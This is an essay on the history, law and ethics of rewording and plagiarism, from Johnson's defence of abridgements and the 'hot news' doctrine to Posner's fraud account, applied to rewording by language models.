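Virgil modelled the *Aeneid* on Homer, and educated Romans could see that he had. Frye writes in *Plagiarize This Paper* (2020) that crediting a source was the exception until fairly recently, and that the glory of the Renaissance lay in rediscovered ideas rather than new ones. Shakespeare took his description of Cleopatra's barge from a translation of Plutarch, turning "pretty, fair boys apparelled as painters do set forth the god Cupid" into "pretty dimpled boys, like smiling Cupids". The American judge Richard Posner traces *West Side Story* back through *Romeo and Juliet* and a forgotten poem by Arthur Brooke to Ovid, and writes that "if these are examples of plagiarism, then we want more plagiarism" (reprinted in *Richard Posner on Art, Plagiarism, and Copyright Infringement*, 2008).

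Some writers objected to copying long before copyright existed. The word "plagiarism" goes back to the Roman poet Martial, who called a man a kidnapper for passing off Martial's verses as his own. But *On the Perception of Plagiarism in Academia* (2021) dates the modern view, that originality is an ideal and plagiarism immoral, to eighteenth-century Europe.

Eighteenth-century English publishers argued about rewording in court. In 1739 the *Gentleman's Magazine* printed a shortened version of a book by the clergyman Joseph Trapp, and the book's owners sued. Samuel Johnson, who worked for the magazine, defended it in *Considerations on the Case of Dr. Trapp's Sermons* (1739). He admitted that an abridgement could reduce the owner's profits, but thought the public gained more than the owner lost. He pointed out that few people would buy or read the 44 volumes of the Royal Society's *Transactions*,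 while many read the abridgement. He argued that banning abridgements would deprive "the busy, the indolent, and the less wealthy part of mankind" of useful books.

Johnson also compared abridgers with critics, who can destroy a book's sales by refuting it, though nobody wanted to ban criticism. This is his weakest argument, because a bad review gives readers a reason not to want the book, while a good abridgement gives them a substitute for it.

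Lord Hardwicke, the judge in the Trapp case, had ordered the magazine to stop printing until it answered the complaint. But in *Gyles v. Wilcox* (1741), about a shortened treatise on criminal law, he accepted that a "real and fair abridgement" was a new book, because it showed the abridger's "invention, learning and judgment". He distinguished this from a book "colourably shortened" to get round the law. *Commentary on Gyles v. Wilcox (1741)* (Deazley, 2008) describes how later judges followed him. In 1761 the publishers of Johnson's own novel *Rasselas* sued a magazine for abridging it and lost, partly because they had already printed an abstract themselves.

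*Gyles* is a limited precedent for AI rewording. Britain ended the freedom to abridge in 1911, and American copyright owners control abridgements too. Deazley also reports that some scholars think the case extended authors' rights. The statute of 1710 gave authors only the right to print and reprint their books, and the judge went further by stopping "colourable" shortenings, even though he allowed fair ones.

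### Jefferson's candle and Lethem's collage

Thomas Jefferson gave the best-known reason for letting ideas circulate, which is that a person who shares an idea still has it. In an 1813 letter, *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Isaac McPherson*, he compared someone who receives an idea from him to someone who lights a candle from his and gets light "without darkening me".

Jefferson's letter *To Isaac McPherson* was about patents on Oliver Evans's milling machinery, and in it he accepted that a society may give inventors exclusive profits to encourage them. His comparison describes what happens once an idea exists and leaves out the work of producing it. A newspaper that exposes a hospital's overcharging loses no knowledge when a rival repeats the story, but it may have spent months investigating.

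In *The ecstasy of influence*, the novelist Jonathan Lethem (2007) applied a similar argument to art. The essay opens by retelling a German story about a middle-aged lodger who becomes obsessed with the young daughter of the house. The story came before Nabokov's *Lolita* and has the same title. Lethem argues that artists who want payment for every reuse of their work "end up attacking their own best audience members". He subtitled the essay "A plagiarism" because he had built it almost entirely from other people's sentences.

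Lethem listed his sources at the end, so the essay is a good defence of reuse but not of hiding it. He has also said that he doesn't support deceptive plagiarism.

### Frye's case against compulsory credit

Brian Frye, a law professor at the University of Kentucky, objects to rules that require credit. He thinks such rules need evidence of good results, such as scholars writing more because others must cite them. In *Aspirational Attribution* (Frye, 2026), he says he has found no convincing evidence of this. Scholars also write to get jobs, tenure and grants, and most of their papers are never cited. He adds that the rules favour established scholars, who tend to see their own ideas everywhere, and concludes that writers should give credit when they think it is helpful or deserved.

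*Plagiarism Pedagogy* (2021) points out that lawyers routinely copy contracts and successful court filings without credit. Their clients pay less as a result and get wording that has already worked.

Frye was replying to *Plagiarism, Copyright, and AI* (2025), in which Lemley and Ouellette say they think "plagiarism machine" may be a fair name for generative AI, because it gets its ideas from sources it is bad at identifying. They want students and scholars who use it to find and credit those sources. Frye considers this unworkable. If a model produces an idea that resembles a published one, he asks how anyone could tell whether the idea was that author's or just conventional wisdom.

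That is a fair question about ideas a model picked up in training, but it is much less of a problem when a user pastes in an article or a chatbot fetches one, because the source is then known. Frye also separates credit from jobs and tenure too sharply, since a hiring committee can reward a scholar only for work it knows is hers. But he is right that his opponents haven't measured what the rules achieve, and he admits he hasn't either.

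### What cheap rewording is good for

Johnson's busy and less wealthy readers can now get something better than an abridgement, such as a contract in plain English, a medical leaflet at a child's reading level, or a Hungarian news story in Spanish. People in power haven't always welcomed such access. Deazley reports that in 1721 an English judge was inclined to agree that translating a Latin treatise didn't infringe its copyright, but blocked the translation anyway because the book contained "strange notions" that he thought were safer in Latin.

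Researchers who write in a second language can also use a model to correct and smooth their own prose. In the past they had to pay an editor or ask a colleague. Martin (2026), in *Automated plagiarism*, notes that using a model this way seems more acceptable than having it write the paper.

Hardly any of these uses require hiding a source. A patient with a simplified leaflet doesn't claim to have written it, and the researcher is rewording her own work. A rule against concealing sources would therefore hardly affect these people, unlike a rule against rewording, which would seriously hinder them.

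### Did the freedom depend on the labour?

Critics can accept all this history and still argue that it no longer applies:

1. Lawmakers and judges could leave rewording free because it took time and skill, so people did it fairly rarely and usually produced something useful.
2. A language model makes it almost free and requires no skill.
3. The old rules therefore no longer strike a fair balance between writers and the public.

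The historical evidence only partly supports the idea that the freedom to reword depended on labour. Hardwicke did care about the abridger's skill. But Johnson valued abridgements because they saved readers time and money, and by that reasoning a cheaper one is better. Jefferson argued that sharing an idea takes nothing from the person who had it, and that argument doesn't depend on how much effort the sharing takes.

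Britain's 1911 law is more helpful to the critics. Deazley cites the legal scholar David Vaver's explanation that writing had become a respectable way to earn a living, so judges and lawmakers could no longer dismiss authors' losses so easily. On this account, Parliament took back a freedom to reword when economic conditions changed, and another legislature could do the same. It would presumably want better evidence of losses from rewording than researchers have produced so far.

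A fall in cost also increases both good and bad rewording, and it could have shifted the balance between them in either direction. A website that paid a freelancer a few dollars for an article had to earn at least that much from it. With a language model, a page that earns one cent from advertising is worth making even if almost nobody benefits from reading it. But it is also now worth simplifying a leaflet for a single patient, which no publisher would have paid for.

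If the argument works, it also applies to spinning, which was already about as cheap, although unreadable articles competed less with writers. The argument is about volume, so it doesn't condemn a person who rewrites one article, whether by hand or with a model. It supports measures such as Amazon's limit on new titles better than it supports a ban on rewording. Such measures don't help a reporter who loses her readers to a single good rewrite.

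### Do people add something that machines don't?

Posner excused Shakespeare's borrowing partly because Shakespeare improved on what he took. Critics of AI can extend this argument, since a person who rewords a text has usually had to understand it and often adds something of their own. If those are the reasons people should be free to reword texts, and a model neither understands a text nor adds to it, then the same freedom shouldn't cover rewording by a model.

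Plenty of human rewording fails this test. The lawyers who turned Westlaw headnotes into questions sometimes did little more than move a word, and Shakespeare's early drafts, now lost, might also have followed Brooke's poem too closely. Students also change a few words in each sentence of a source they only half understand. Martin mentions the writing scholar Howard, who calls this patchwriting and argues that teachers should treat it as part of learning rather than as cheating. A student who has a model do the paraphrasing misses that practice, which harms the student rather than the source's author.

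The evidence about what rewriters add is better. In tests by Metales and colleagues, journalists who reworked shared material added far more names, figures and quotations than the models did. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models were told to keep every fact, and a human rewriter with the same instructions would have added little too. But a model working only from an article can't telephone the hospital for more facts, even if the explanations it adds are useful.

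Whether a model understands what it rewords may not matter much here. Hardwicke looked for judgment in the abridgement, and a reader who needs a clear summary benefits from it whether a person or a model wrote it. A rule based on what the rewriter contributed would therefore condemn most spinning and much hurried human rewriting, but it would excuse a journalist who uses a model to combine five reports and then adds her own interviews.

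### Who is deceived?

Posner (2003), in *The Truth about Plagiarism*, rejects the comparison of plagiarism with theft, because the author still has the book. He considers it a kind of fraud. Applied to rewording, his account runs like this:

1. Someone presents a reworded text as their own original work.
2. Readers believe it, and do something they wouldn't have done if they had known the truth.
3. The copier therefore gains a reputation or reward by fraud, at the expense of honest competitors.

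Posner's later book, quoted in *Judgment of Plagiarism*, describes a teacher who gives a bad student a good grade for a copied paper. If the teacher grades on a curve, the rest of the class suffers. Similarly, if two reporters apply for a job and one has a folder of reworded investigations, the main victim may be the other applicant rather than the people who did the investigating.

This is a strong argument against uncredited rewording, but it applies as much to a person who rewords by hand and hides the source as to a machine. It applies less well to the old article spinners, who were mostly trying to fool search engines. It doesn't apply where readers don't expect originality. Posner gives the examples of textbooks and judges' opinions, whose writers don't claim that their ideas are new.

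Shakespeare is a harder case than Posner's examples suggest. According to *The Problem with Plagiarism*, The New Atlantis' 2007 review of Posner's book, Posner accepted that most of Shakespeare's audience wouldn't have known about the borrowing. They were deceived only if they cared about it, and presumably they had come for a good play. An editor who hires a reporter, or a university that awards a doctorate, cares very much whether the work is borrowed.

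Posner also wanted to limit the word "plagiarism" to deceptive literal copying, and called most other failures to give credit "venial". That rule makes less sense now, because someone who has a model reword every sentence of a stolen paper deceives readers as thoroughly as someone who copies it word for word. Posner's test of what readers rely on is a better guide. He also thought heavy punishment made sense partly because plagiarism is hard to detect. In 2007 he expected software to make plagiarism much harder to get away with, which was reasonable before language models could reword text to evade text matching.

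Chatbots are a difficult case for this account. Someone who asks about the hospital doesn't imagine that the chatbot interviewed the staff, so there may be no fraud even if the answer never mentions the newspaper, but the reporter still loses her credit. Lemley and Ouellette similarly argue that, in academic writing, a note that AI helped is unlikely to satisfy the people whose ideas it used. Readers can also object to being misled even when it doesn't affect their decisions. *Jonathan Letham, on Influence* (2007) objects that Lethem overlooks the sense of violation people feel when they learn that a book isn't what it claimed to be. Naming the source would address both complaints and leave everyone free to reword.

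### Who pays for the facts?

Crediting a news organization doesn't pay for its reporting. In the 1910s the Associated Press (AP) gathered news and telegraphed it to its member newspapers. A rival agency, International News Service (INS), read AP stories on public bulletin boards and in early editions, sometimes rewrote them, and telegraphed them to its own customers. Newspapers across the country took time to print, so some INS customers could compete with AP members on AP's own news.

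AP hadn't copyrighted the stories, and nobody can copyright the news itself. But in the U.S. Supreme Court's *International News Service v. The Associated Press* (1918), the majority gave AP a limited right against its competitor, though not against the public. The reasoning became known as the "hot news" doctrine:

1. Gathering news costs a lot of money.
2. If a competitor can sell the same news while it is still fresh, without paying to gather it, the gatherer may not recover that cost.
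3. Fewer people will then gather news.
4. Courts should therefore stop competitors from doing this while the news is fresh.

The majority in *INS v. AP* thought that INS made its wrong worse by rewriting the stories and leaving out AP's name, but that it would have been wrong even without doing so. Holmes (1918) disagreed, seeing "no general right to forbid other people repeating" published words merely because they had taken labour to produce. He would have let INS use the news straight away if it credited AP. Brandeis (1918) stressed that INS had got the news lawfully, by reading public bulletins and buying newspapers. INS's lawyers warned that a win for AP would give it "absolute dominion over the news of the country", because AP didn't sell its service to every newspaper that wanted it.

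Later courts greatly narrowed the doctrine. The decision rested on a kind of federal judge-made law that the Supreme Court abolished in 1938, so it is "no longer good law", according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. Some states kept their own versions, but federal copyright law overrides most claims under them. In 1997 the Second Circuit let Motorola send basketball scores to pagers despite the National Basketball Association's objections, but suggested that a narrow hot news claim might survive if a direct competitor's free riding threatened a service's existence.

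The same court tested that suggestion in 2011. Three banks were spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on share research, which they gave to clients before the markets opened in the hope of earning commissions on the clients' trades. A website called Theflyonthewall.com, or Fly, published the recommendations early, in headlines such as "EQIX: Equinox initiated with a Buy at BofA/Merrill. Target $110." The trial judge ordered Fly to wait between thirty minutes and several hours before publishing them. The appeals court reversed that order in *Barclays Capital Inc v. Theflyonthewall.com, Inc* (Sack, 2011). The banks' win over passages Fly had copied word for word from 17 reports still stood, but they couldn't stop it from reporting the recommendations in its own words.

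According to White & Case's *Court Rejects Hot News Protection*, the court didn't regard Fly as a free rider. Fly's staff did some reporting of their own, collecting the recommendations from traders, chat rooms and other news outlets. An automated podcast that retells a student newspaper's story 17 minutes after publication looks much more like INS. The newspaper might have a better claim than the banks had, if a court still recognised such a claim.

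Hot news is the only one of these arguments under which even an honest and thorough rewording is wrong. It applies equally to people, since INS rewrote AP's stories without a machine, and would apply to a spinner that competed with a newspaper quickly enough. But it protects only fresh news, and only against competitors. A few hours' protection might be enough for a news agency's scoop, but would do little for a hospital investigation that people read about for weeks.

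There is also little evidence yet that AI rewording stops newspapers from recovering their costs. If it does, naming the newspapers as sources won't solve the problem. Fly named the bank in its headlines, and investors wanted the headlines because they knew which bank had made the recommendation.
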